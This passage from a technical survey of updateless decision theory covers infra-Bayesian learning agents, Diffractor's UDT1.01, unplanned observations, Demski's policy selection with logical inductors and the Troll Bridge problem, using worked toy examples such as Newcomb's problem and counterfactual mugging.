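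*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the update practical in small problems. It describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems where the agent faces the same choice in every round. The agent's set of beliefs is like a polygon, and the worst case is always at one of the corners, so the agent stores only the corners. The update creates no new corners because it maps straight lines to straight lines. The agent also shortens its history. For a slot machine whose rounds are independent, it records only how many times it has played and how many times it has won.

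This saves a lot of computation when a few corners describe the whole set. It doesn't help with the general method for policy-dependent problems, because every environment there is the worst case for some policy and so has to be kept in the set.

One of the experiments used Newcomb's problem, with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose optimally, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, and its beliefs about the boxes depended directly on its policy, so the experiment tested whether it could choose a policy without using the carried terms. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems, where those terms matter most, to future work.

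Another of their experiments measured how many points an agent gives up by planning for the worst. The agent chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In a "risky" world, that machine could also lose the agent 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a standard Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1 per cent suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell about 40 points short of the best policy, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior fell 0.4 points short.

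Other work in this area has concentrated on how much an agent loses while it is learning, rather than on how long its calculations take. Examples include *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The latter gives a learning algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its losses, and lists as an open question when that algorithm, or any other with low losses, can run efficiently.

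### Storing only the effect on expected utility

The update rule uses the agent's policy in the unreached branches only to calculate λ and b. In developing UDT1.01, Diffractor suggested that the agent might estimate such quantities directly, without working out the policy they depend on. For each situation it might face later, the agent would store how much each action there would raise or lower its current expected utility.

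These numbers are closely related to the slopes used in gradient ascent, except that the agent estimates each one directly instead of adding it up from a table of influences. If Omega predicts correctly 80 per cent of the time, paying is worth 35 dollars and refusing 10, so the agent stores only the difference, 25, for paying on tails. It could learn this number by playing many rounds under each policy and comparing its average winnings, even if it never found out that there was a predictor.

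Diffractor gives the example of a person who keeps secrets even when it seems better to reveal them. The person may have good reason to think this habit is beneficial in general without being able to say which situations it improves.

The summary is smaller because it doesn't track pairs of situations. At n = 10 in the binary case, the affine description takes about 4.2 million numbers. By Diffractor's rough count, which may be off by a constant factor, an agent that records only how each decision affects its present expected utility needs about |A| × |O|^n numbers, or about 2,000 in the same case. The agent's later selves need their own estimates, but in the binary case each has about half as many future situations to consider as the one before, so keeping the estimates of every self along one history only doubles the total.

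However, an agent that stores only the summary can't revise its estimates piece by piece. The 25 dollars in the example is a gain of 30 through the heads branch minus an average cost of 5 on tails. If the agent learns that Omega has cut the prize from 100 dollars to 10, the gain falls to 3 and paying becomes a bad policy, with a total of −2. An agent that stored only the 25 can't make this correction and has to estimate the total from scratch.

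The proposal can also miss gains that require a large change in behaviour, as the tangent approximation can. The agent's earlier selves may have stored different estimates for the same decision, so a complete procedure has to specify which estimate to use.

### Grouping similar situations

Two thousand numbers are manageable, but the count still grows exponentially, to about 2.1 billion at n = 30. Diffractor suggests avoiding this exponential growth by sorting future situations into bins and storing one set of estimates per bin. If the number of bins grows as a fixed power of n, so does the length of the description. With n² bins, the agent would need 1,800 numbers at n = 30.

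Diffractor knew of no principled way to choose the bins, and kept the exponential version. Two situations belong in the same bin if the agent's actions in them have the same effect on its present expected utility. Sorting situations this way would require estimating those effects one by one, which the bins were meant to avoid.

Sorting situations by how similar they look can lead to bad decisions. Suppose some of the beings who ask the agent for 10 dollars after tails are cheats, who use the same words as Omega but never pay after heads. A policy of paying is worth 45 dollars with a perfect Omega and −5 dollars with a cheat. An agent that puts both in one bin will pay everyone if there are fewer than nine cheats for every Omega, and no one if there are more. With ten cheats for every Omega, it gives up 45 dollars per genuine offer, even if it could have told the two apart by some small detail.

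In other cases very few bins would be enough, but the agent has no way to find them. One example is the affine environment that rewards agreement with a fixed policy π*. At n = 10, playing action 1 raises the chance of the good first observation by 1/1,023 at decision points where π* plays 1, and lowers it by the same amount where π* plays 0. Two bins would describe these effects perfectly, but the agent would already have to know π* to sort the decision points into them.

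## Handling conclusions that no policy planned for

The value of 25 dollars that the agent stored for paying on tails came from an estimate of Omega's accuracy. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, paying is worth 100p − 55 dollars more than refusing, which is 25 dollars at p = 0.8 and −2 dollars at p = 0.53. Suppose the agent has a copy of Omega's program and can estimate p only by studying the program for an hour. The agent will pay if the estimate is 0.8 and refuse if it is 0.53. But the policies it is choosing between specify only what to do on tails, not what to do on tails after estimating p at 0.53.

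The estimate changes what the agent does, just as the news of the coin does, so it makes sense to count it as an observation. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) builds an updateless procedure around this idea. An observation is plannable if the policy lists a reaction to it in advance, as with the news of tails. It is unplanned if it affects the action although the policy lists no reaction to it, as with the result of the hour's study. A fact such as the millionth digit of pi can be either. It is plannable for an agent whose policy lists an action for each value of the digit, and unplanned for an agent that works out the digit while choosing its policy.

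Nearly all the numbers that the earlier methods use are unplanned, including the influences, the expected utilities and the agent's guess about its own default policy. UDT1.1 avoids the issue by assuming that the prior already contains these numbers. But if the prior is detailed enough to capture complicated patterns, including patterns in the agent's own behaviour, the agent has to compute the numbers it needs from the prior, and the results are unplanned observations.

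The agent could stop computing, freeze its estimates and choose a policy. The estimates would still be unplanned, and any mistakes in them would become permanent. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects that an agent bound by its early beliefs about mathematics may follow a bad strategy forever because of one early error.

### Adding the estimates to the table

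The agent could instead plan for its estimates by giving each possible result its own entry in the policy. In the example, the policy would include the rule "on tails, pay if the estimate is 0.8 and refuse if it is 0.53".

To choose these entries well, the agent has to answer new questions. For example, if the estimate comes out at 0.8, the agent has to work out whether Omega's payment after heads would also depend on what the agent would have done if the estimate had been 0.53. Its conclusion is another unplanned observation, and giving that conclusion its own entries raises more questions of the same kind.

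The table grows very quickly. With three binary observations and two actions, the agent has seven decision points. Even in an affine environment, it needs 49 numbers to describe how each decision influences what happens at each decision point. If it records only the sign of each number, there are 2^49 possible sets of findings, so a table with an entry for every decision point under every set has 7 × 2^49 entries, or about 3.9 × 10^15. To choose those entries well, the agent needs an influence for every pair of them, or about 1.6 × 10^31 numbers. In general, it needs about N² influences to fill a table with N entries, so it always relies on more numbers than the table has entries.

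An agent can plan for some of its conclusions in advance but not all of them. To write a good policy, it has to find out what would happen if it followed various policies, and it doesn't yet have a policy for reacting to what it finds.

### Two trees

Two trees can illustrate the situation. The contracted tree of observations is the tree of histories from the earlier sections. It branches only when an observation arrives from the environment. The expanded tree also branches on the agent's epistemic state, meaning everything it believes at that moment, including its estimates of expected utilities, its own policy and how its actions affect other situations.

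Suppose the agent makes three decisions, receives a binary observation between them, and can be in any of 100 epistemic states before each decision, far fewer than a real agent could be in. The contracted tree, which ignores these states, has seven decision points. The expanded tree, which includes them, has 100 + 20,000 + 4,000,000 = 4,020,100 decision points. Each history of two observations corresponds to one point in the contracted tree and a million in the expanded one.

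An agent's later actions can therefore look random to its earlier self even if the agent never randomises. If the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an hour's study will put p above 0.55, before studying it expects to pay with probability 0.6 if the coin lands tails.

The versions of the agent in the expanded tree also don't all agree on a single environment e, because the agent's beliefs about how actions affect probabilities depend on its epistemic state. Suppose two versions each make one decision, and each choice of action 1 raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5. If one version works this out but the other wrongly concludes that action 0 is better, the chance is 0.5 instead of 1, although both versions want the same outcome.

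Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) met the same difficulty in *Understanding Trust*, which studies when an agent has no incentive to rewrite itself. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks for longer, and its empirical observations alone don't account for the change. They therefore define a policy as a function from the agent's full list of beliefs to actions, instead of from observations to actions. But a logical inductor has no probabilities for the belief states that such a policy is supposed to cover. At any moment, it assigns prices to finitely many statements, and a statement that lists all of those prices is far longer than any statement it has priced.

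### The value of deciding late

Letting unplanned information affect an action is useful because a later decision can respond to more facts. Suppose a hidden coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the agent earns 1 for naming the side correctly. An agent that fixes its guess before looking earns 0.5 on average, while one that looks first earns 1.

In symbols, let x be the state of the world, y the action and f(x, y) the payoff. For any fixed probabilities over x,

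max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)].

The left side is the value of choosing one action in advance, and the right side is the value of choosing after seeing x. The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen x can always ignore it.

The agent can instead choose a lookup table in advance, a function g that assigns a guess to each side of the coin. There are four such functions, and "name the side that shows" earns 1, as much as waiting does. An updateless agent therefore loses nothing in ordinary problems by deciding before it looks. If the world responds to g itself, as in counterfactual mugging, choosing g in advance can earn more than waiting.

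But to write the right table, the agent has to know both f and how the world responds to g. Suppose the agent will see the coin but hasn't worked out the scoring rule, which depends on a certain digit of pi. If the digit is even, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that shows, and if it is odd, for naming the other side. Before the agent computes the digit, each of the four tables has expected earnings of 0.5. If it computes the digit before naming a side, it earns 1.

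The agent could add the digit to the table, which would then have four entries and 16 possible versions. The best version earns 1, but to find it the agent must already know that an even digit means naming the side that shows. If the agent has not worked out which parity goes with which rule, each of the 16 versions is worth 0.5, and it again does better by thinking first.

An agent that can't be completely updateless can still meet a weaker standard, which is to do at least as well at any history as if it had committed in advance to an action that depends only on that history. If an agent's thinking reliably makes it do worse than a fixed plan would, it is misusing its ability to think. For example, an agent in the coin game that gets the digit wrong 60 per cent of the time and acts on its answer earns 0.4 on average, so it would do better to stop calculating and always say "heads".

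This standard rules out agents that would regret having been able to think, but it doesn't require an agent to do as well as it would with the best possible use of everything it might learn. To meet the standard in a wide range of environments, an agent would probably first work out what kind of environment it is in, and then make plans that take its other branches into account. So it has to learn when to behave as if it had not learned certain things.

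### Choosing an algorithm at each history

UDT1.01 is Diffractor's attempt at a procedure that meets this standard. The agent assigns each history an algorithm, or a random mixture of algorithms, where an ordinary policy would assign an action. The algorithm takes the agent's epistemic state as input and returns an action. Because the history is plannable, the agent can choose the algorithm in advance without having to decide what it will return.

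In the example with Omega's program, the agent might consider three algorithms for tails: always refuse, always pay, or study the program for an hour and pay if p is above 0.55. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.53, the study always gives the right answer, and Omega takes the study into account when it predicts. Compared with always refusing, always paying gains 25 dollars if p is 0.8 and loses 2 dollars if p is 0.53, for an average gain of 11.50 dollars. Studying raises the average gain to 12.50 dollars, because the agent refuses when p is 0.53 and avoids the loss.

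The main result claimed for UDT1.01 compares small changes to such an assignment. Take any history h, any mixture π(h) that the agent currently runs there and any rival algorithm A. Then for a small share ε, to first order,

EU[(1 − ε) × π(h) + ε × UDT1.01] ≥ EU[(1 − ε) × π(h) + ε × A].

The result means that replacing a little of the current mixture with UDT1.01 helps at least as much as replacing the same amount with A. For example, if the agent currently always refuses, giving 1 per cent of the mixture to "always pay" gains 11.5 cents, and giving it to "study first" gains 12.5 cents. If the result holds, giving it to UDT1.01 gains at least 12.5 cents.

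The competing algorithms include those that ignore the epistemic state and always return the same action, so the result covers the comparison with fixed commitments. The argument for running UDT1.01 alone is that the result holds for every current mixture, so the agent never finds a better algorithm to add, however much UDT1.01 it already runs.

The result covers only changes at one history at a time, so it doesn't guarantee the best overall assignment, and the coordination failures of UDT1.0 can remain.

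At a history, UDT1.01 mostly follows the cruder gradient procedure described earlier, which plays the action with the steepest slope outright. Diffractor arrived at this procedure by asking which algorithm a gradient step would favour and simplifying the resulting equation under several assumptions. The equation also produced some terms missing from an earlier version of UDT1.01.

### Whose beliefs to use

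UDT1.01 evaluates an action by adding up four kinds of terms. The agent's estimates change as it thinks, so the procedure has to specify which version of the agent supplies the beliefs for each kind.

| Term | What it measures | Beliefs used |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on what happens after the action | The agent's present beliefs |
| Retrocausal | Effects on the agent's own past, through predictions of the action | Those of the earlier self whose prospects the action affects |
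| Acausal | Effects on branches the agent is not in | Those of the latest self that did not know which branch it would be in |
| Correction | Mistakes that an earlier self expected a later self to make | Those of the earlier self that foresaw the mistake |

In a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and takes it to town only if the driver predicts that it will pay 10,000 dollars on arrival. The causal effect of paying is that the agent loses 10,000 dollars. The retrocausal effect is that agents who pay are more likely to get the lift. Nothing has to travel back in time for this to happen, because the driver acts on a prediction. If the agent in the desert valued a rescue at a million dollars and thought that being a payer raised its chance of rescue by 0.9, the retrocausal effect was worth 900,000 dollars to it. UDT1.01 uses the estimates that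 the agent made in the desert, before it knew whether the driver would stop.

What the agent does can depend on which beliefs it uses. Suppose Omega tosses the coin at noon. The agent's estimate of p is 0.53 at 9:00 and, after it studies Omega's program, 0.8 at 11:59. The coin falls tails. The causal term for paying is ½ × (−10) = −5 dollars. The acausal term is ½ × 100 × (2p − 1), which is 3 dollars at p = 0.53 and 30 dollars at p = 0.8. The agent refuses if it uses the earlier estimate and pays if it uses the later one.

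UDT1.01 uses the estimate from 11.59, and each of the other candidates has a problem:

- The version of the agent that sees heads is not in the agent's past, so it had no chance to commit the agent to anything. Its beliefs may also be impossible to work out. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, there may be no fact about what the agent would have believed had the digit been different.
- The agent doesn't yet have access to the beliefs of its future selves.
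- At 12.01 the agent knows that heads did not happen, so it gives no weight to what Omega would have done after heads. At 11.59 it would have wanted to prevent itself from reasoning this way.
- At nine in the morning the agent could have committed itself, but it would have preferred to leave the decision until 11.59, when it would know more.

So the agent uses the most recent self that could still make a commitment and had not yet seen the outcome. For causal effects, that is the present self.

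The agent can override an earlier self's estimates, because UDT1.01 adds them to the causal term. Suppose that after the toss the agent discovers it needs its last 10 dollars for medicine worth 100 dollars to it. The causal term for paying becomes ½ × (−100) = −50 dollars, which outweighs the 30 dollars from the acausal term, so the agent keeps the money. But if it can raise another 10 dollars by selling something worth 20 dollars to it, the causal term is only −10 dollars, so it sells and pays Omega. New information can override a commitment when the stakes turn out much higher than the earlier self expected, but the agent still looks for a cheap way to honor the commitment.

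The correction term covers cases where waiting for a better-informed self would do harm. If the agent expects to undervalue secrecy by 8 dollars on average when someone later asks it for a secret, the correction adds 8 dollars to the value of keeping the secret. If it expects its later estimate to be equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, the average error is zero and the agent makes no correction.

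UDT1.01 weights the retrocausal, acausal and correction terms by influence measures. If such influence is rare and its total is limited, the causal term will determine most of the agent's choices, and UDT1.01 will usually act much like an ordinary agent that updates.

### When deferring a decision pays

The preference for the better-informed self depends on an argument about the value of delay. Suppose action A is worth 6, and action B is worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the result of a calculation the agent hasn't done. B is worth 5 on average, so an agent that decides now chooses A and gets 6. An agent that waits for the result chooses B half the time and A the other half, for an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

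The general argument has three steps:

1. The later self picks the action with the highest later estimate, which is at least as high as its estimate for any particular action.
2. So the agent's present expectation of that highest estimate is at least as high as its present expectation of the later estimate for any particular action.
3. If the agent's present estimate for each action equals its expectation of the later estimate, then deferring is worth at least as much as the best action it could choose now.

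The condition in step 3 is the law of iterated expectations. Bayesian agents satisfy it by construction, but logical inductors satisfy it only in the limit of long running times. The argument also ignores any loss from thinking. If doing the calculation in the example reduced the agent's payoff by more than 2, the agent would do better to choose A at once.

The argument also requires a further assumption, because committing to an action now can have different consequences from taking it later. For every action, the expected utility of committing to it now must be no higher than the value the agent now expects its later self to assign to that action if it defers. Diffractor considers this assumption the most doubtful step.

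The assumption fails when an opponent can see early commitments but can't predict later decisions. Suppose two players have 10 dollars to divide, and the opponent makes the agent a single offer. If the opponent has seen the agent commit to refusing anything below 8 dollars, it offers 8. Otherwise it offers 5, because it can't work out what the agent would do. Committing early to refuse low offers is therefore worth 8 dollars to the agent. But if the agent defers until it has the offer of 5, refusing is worth nothing, so it accepts and ends up with 3 dollars less.

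The agent would not need this early commitment if its opponent were a better predictor. If the opponent could tell that the agent would later refuse anything below 8 dollars, it would offer 8 even without an announcement. So the assumption fails most clearly against opponents that can read an announcement but can't follow the agent's reasoning. It can also fail if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a particular direction.

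Demski and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they sketch a proof that an agent using UDT1.0 never strictly prefers an action that rewrites its own policy. The proof requires, among other things, that each rewrite changes only one entry, that the agent has no problems coordinating its decisions, and that it expects to do at least as well by leaving a decision to its own maximising rule as by fixing the best action it can name now. An agent with limited computing power may not meet this last assumption, since it may assign a low value to "I will do whatever scores best" if it hasn't worked out what that involves. Demski and colleagues consider the assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

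### What is missing from UDT1.01

Diffractor hoped to use a logical inductor to supply the beliefs that UDT1.01 needs, but could not get the two to work together directly, partly because the procedure needs beliefs about a very large number of possible future situations. The fifth instalment of the series develops implicit beliefs that an agent can query later, which was a step towards a solution but not a complete one. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), also by Wyeth, concludes that there is still no satisfactory theory of how an agent should reason about computations it has not finished, and that this is a problem for the usual conception of UDT.

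The optimality result also depends on assumptions that Diffractor called concerningly strong and planned to discuss in later instalments. The choice of whose beliefs to use depends partly on the deferral assumption. Without a full list of the assumptions, it is hard to tell how many realistic environments the result covers, or whether it would still hold if the agent's beliefs contained small errors.

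Only the first five of the series' ten planned posts have appeared. LessWrong dates them between 27 March and 18 April 2024, and its list of posts on updateless decision theory, which runs to February 2026, has no sixth. The algorithm promised in the description of *UDT1.01* was planned for the eighth post, which is one of the missing five.

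## Choosing the policy after a short computation

A logical inductor's beliefs improve the longer it runs, so a simple agent could run one for as long as time allows and then take the action with the highest expected utility at its latest prices. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that such an agent is not updateless about the results of its own computations. Abram Demski published a way around this problem in December 2017, more than six years before UDT1.01. His method is much cruder than UDT1.01, but it works with an unmodified logical inductor.

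### Garrabrant's obstacle

In Garrabrant's game, the agent takes either 5 or 10 dollars. Before choosing, it learns a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A powerful predictor knows the agent very well but doesn't know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100 dollars, provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. Judged before the agent learns the bit, two of its policies compare like this:

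- Always take the 10: 10 dollars
- Take the 5 on 0 and the 10 on 1: ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.50 dollars

An agent that learns the bit first and then maximises always takes the 10, because when the bit is 0 there is no reward to win, and when it is 1 the agent's action does not affect what the predictor expects it to do on 0. Garrabrant lets the agent play a long series of these games and act at random in a small share of them, so that it experiences both actions. The agent still converges to taking the 10 almost every time.

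Garrabrant compares the game, which looks contrived, to poker and to keeping secrets. Someone who has no secret may refuse to answer a question, even if it hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have a secret.

If the bit came from a coin, UDT1.1 would solve the game by choosing a policy using the prior. When the bit is the result of a computation, a logical inductor has no suitable prior to use. Its later prices don't come from conditioning its early prices on new facts, because new traders keep entering the market and money keeps moving between them.

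### The procedure

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses the inductor's own early prices in place of the missing prior. The agent faces a sequence of separate problems and cares only about the one in front of it. In problem n it has time to run the inductor for n steps. It also has a set of candidate policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's prices as input and returns an action. Policy selection then works as follows:

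1. The agent runs the inductor for only m = f(n) steps, where f(n) is far smaller than n.
2. For each candidate program, it uses these early prices to estimate the expected utility of choosing that program.
3. It chooses the program with the highest estimate, except in a small share of problems, where it explores by choosing a program at random.
4. It runs the inductor up to step n, gives the resulting prices to the chosen program and takes the action that the program returns.

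In symbols, the agent normally chooses the candidate c that maximises

E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and the agent chooses c in problem x].

The x is there because n may be too long to appear in any statement that the inductor has assigned a probability by step m, so the agent rates each candidate on an unspecified problem for which f has the value m. Demski expects this to do little harm, since the chosen program can look up statements about the actual n later.

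Like UDT1.01's algorithms, the candidates react to beliefs that the agent doesn't have yet. A program can do this without a table of every possible belief state. Two short examples are "take the action with the highest expected utility at the final prices" and "pay Omega regardless of what the final prices imply about the digit".

Exploration addresses the other obstacle in Garrabrant's post, which is that an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose a rich trader bets that something terrible will happen if the agent takes 10 dollars instead of 5. The agent acts on the resulting prices and takes the 5. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next problem. If the agent sometimes takes the 10 anyway, the trader loses money and the prices improve. But exploring also means that the agent sometimes does something it has good reason to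 avoid, which could be disastrous.

Demski's exploration is pseudorandom. A fixed rule determines when the agent explores and which program it then chooses. The rule goes against whatever the early prices predict, so no trader active at step f(n) can anticipate the exploration, but a predictor that computes for longer can. This helps in problems like Newcomb's. Suppose an agent that usually takes both boxes explores by taking only one. If the predictor couldn't foresee this, the agent finds the opaque box empty and concludes that taking one box is worse. If the predictor could foresee it, the box is full, and the agent learns how the predictor responds to each policy.

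The set of candidates must grow slowly, but it does have to grow, or it might never include the best program. Suppose ten programs are each worth 0.5 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 99.9 per cent, so the agent almost always chooses a program that looks better than it is. Demski argues that the market can correct this, because a trader could find all the programs whose estimates are close to the highest and bet that they are overrated. But the trader has to do this within the time limit at step f(n), which it can't do if candidates are added too fast. Demski thought it quite likely that some rate of growth would work, but did not derive one.

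### How early the choice comes

Demski gives log(n) as an example of a suitable f. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that can run the inductor for a million steps chooses its policy after about 20 steps. With f(n) = √n, it would choose after 1,000. The table shows how many problems the agent must go through before its early prices come from a run of a given length.

| Steps behind the early prices | Problem number if f(n) = √n | Problem number if f(n) = log₂(n) |
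|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 1.1 × 10^301 |

If the inductor's prices become a sensible guide to policies only after 1,000 steps, an agent that uses the latest prices directly has sensible ones by problem 1,000. With the logarithm, no agent will ever reach step 1,000. A convergence result holds at any of these speeds because it concerns only the limit as n goes to infinity.

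### Problems that policy selection solves

At step f(n) in Garrabrant's game, the agent has not yet learned the bit. If the prices are sensible by then, they favour the program that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1.

Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi works the same way, as long as the digit is too hard to compute by step f(n). The early prices then put the chance of an even digit near one half, so the agent chooses a program that always pays, even if the prices at step n show for certain that the digit is even. In problem one million, a digit that takes 500 steps to compute is hard enough if f is the logarithm, but not if f is the square root. With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays on easier digits, but it chooses its policies from cruder beliefs.

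Stuart Armstrong asked in a comment whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide at once how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise a mugging. Ignoring the digit would work as a special rule, but information doesn't generally divide into facts to use and facts to ignore, and a policy can respond to each fact in whatever way works best.

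Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher's statement of the problem and describes a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev. In that model, the agent can simulate the predictor, while the predictor has stronger axioms and can prove what the agent will do. With logical inductors, the agent and predictor need to differ only in how long they run, because an inductor that runs for long enough also learns to trust the stronger axioms. The predictor runs its inductor for g(n) steps, where g(n) is less than n.

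Suppose the transparent box holds 1 dollar, and the predictor puts 100 dollars in the opaque box if it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take only that box. An agent that decides at step n can work out what the predictor did. Taking both boxes is then worth 1 dollar more, so the agent takes both. The predictor learns from earlier problems to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets 1 dollar each time.

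With policy selection, the agent can get the 100 dollars if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). At step f(n), the agent can't yet tell what the predictor will do, but the predictor has time to run the whole computation that selects the policy. If n is a million, f(n) is 20 and g(n) is 1,000, for example, the early prices can reflect that the predictor rewards programs that take one box. Because of the 95 per cent cut-off, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes 4 per cent of the time, for an average of 100.04 dollars. If the predictor ran for only 15 steps, the agent would know the contents of the box before choosing its policy, and would take both.

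Policy selection leads the agent to refuse some demands for money. In a problem called XOR blackmail, an honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, an agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, and loses 990 dollars on average. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only after a disaster and pays nothing. Since the policy doesn't change the chance of disaster, policy selection converges to refusing.

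A slow f can't help with facts the agent has from the start. In another of Demski's examples, a creator wants flowers planted and runs only agents that will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having run. Policy selection leads the agent to plant flowers if it chooses its policy before knowing whether the creator runs it. If its axioms already imply that it is running, it is never uncertain about this, so it sees only the disadvantage of planting.

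### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, a problem due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets a utility of 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing. But if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

The agent might fail to do so through bad luck. If its first estimates are against crossing, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll's response confirms the estimates. Demski sketched an argument that the agent ends up refusing to cross even if its first estimates are good. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0", and let n be large enough that the prices at step f(n) are consistent with the proofs found by then.

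1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of S by step f(n).
2. The early prices then value crossing at about 0 and staying at 5, so the best-rated program doesn't cross.
3. If the agent crosses all the same, it must be exploring.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so S is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if S is provable, S is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
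6. Once it has the proof, it stops crossing except when it explores, and the troll then makes S true.

A slower-growing f only delays the problem, because the early inductor eventually reaches the proof as long as f keeps growing. If the proof appeared at step 1,000, an agent using the square root as f would stop crossing at problem one million, and one using the base-2 logarithm would stop at about problem 10^301.

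Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment on Demski's post. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial money really wanted the agent to cross. Such a trader might keep the price of crossing high even after a proof of S appeared, and step 2 would then fail. Demski answered that the trader would immediately lose its influence in an inductor whose probabilities jump to 100 per cent on proof, but agreed that the point needed more careful checking, especially for other kinds of inductor.

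Diffractor took up the question in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) and concluded that inductors whose probabilities jump on proof probably do fail. Standard logical inductors also seem able to fail, for a less obvious reason. Once there is a proof of S, a trader can buy shares in S without risking any money, so the standard rules put no limit on how many it buys. A small trader can then place a bet enormous enough to swamp the rich one. (This loophole also breaks Garrabrant's argument about the trader who keeps the agent away from the 10 dollars, although Diffractor suspected that an inductor could still go wrong there if proofs arrived in an unlucky order.)

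Diffractor's modified inductor limits how many shares a trader can buy based on its remaining money. In this version of the problem, staying is worth 0.5 and crossing safely is worth 1. A rich trader starts buying whenever the market values crossing at less than 0.51, and spends whatever is needed to keep the value above 0.505. Each share it buys for about 51 cents pays a dollar unless the agent was exploring, so the traders on the other side lose money on average. A proof of S would no longer make the agent refuse to cross, so step 2 fails and the agent crosses.

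This result assumes that a conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls is true and that news of past crossings does not arrive in an order that favours explosions. The modified market is also not strictly a logical inductor, because a fast trader with rapidly growing bets could exploit it, though Diffractor argues that it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper. Diffractor called the solution horribly hacky. Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that the agent escapes only because it responds too weakly to proofs, so improving its beliefs by making it respect logic more closely would make its decisions worse.

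*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests a different way to block step 2. The agent's estimate of what happens if it crosses would be separate from the market's conditional expectation, so a proof of S need not change the estimate. The two would have to agree in the situations the agent actually meets. Demski had not constructed such an agent, and wrote that none of the proposals in the post would deal with counterfactual mugging.

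### What policy selection leaves to its builder

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", but noted that it solves more problems at once than any other trick known at the time. Policy selection works if the agent chooses after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever it should be updateless about. The results are asymptotic and don't show which f gives this timing, and people disagree about whether a right f exists.

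*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks. Because an inductor's guarantees cover only the long run, letting the agent decide how long to think doesn't remove the difficulty, as Demski noted in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). UDT2, an earlier proposal, gives the agent this choice, and a policy-selecting agent can do much the same by choosing the program "think for longer, then choose a policy". In both cases, the agent's early beliefs must at least be good enough to show how unreliable they are, or the agent may commit too soon.

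Once the agent has chosen a program, it cannot switch to another. The program may be able to work out what a better program would do and copy it, but the method does not guarantee this. Demski regarded this as a gap, because an agent should ideally be able to keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choices.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also do without logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Their agent doesn't estimate the probabilities of mathematical statements first. It faces an endless series of decision problems and learns from the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Its advisers are simple programs called hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent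 chooses an option and states its own estimate of the reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the total amount by which rewards fall short of promises in those tests grows without limit.

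An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. For example, a hypothesis with 0.8 in money that promises a reward of 0.9 can bid only 0.8, and if the reward is 0.5, it is left with 0.5. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The agent takes only slightly longer to run than the time limit on its hypotheses, by a factor that has to grow but can grow as slowly as the builder likes.

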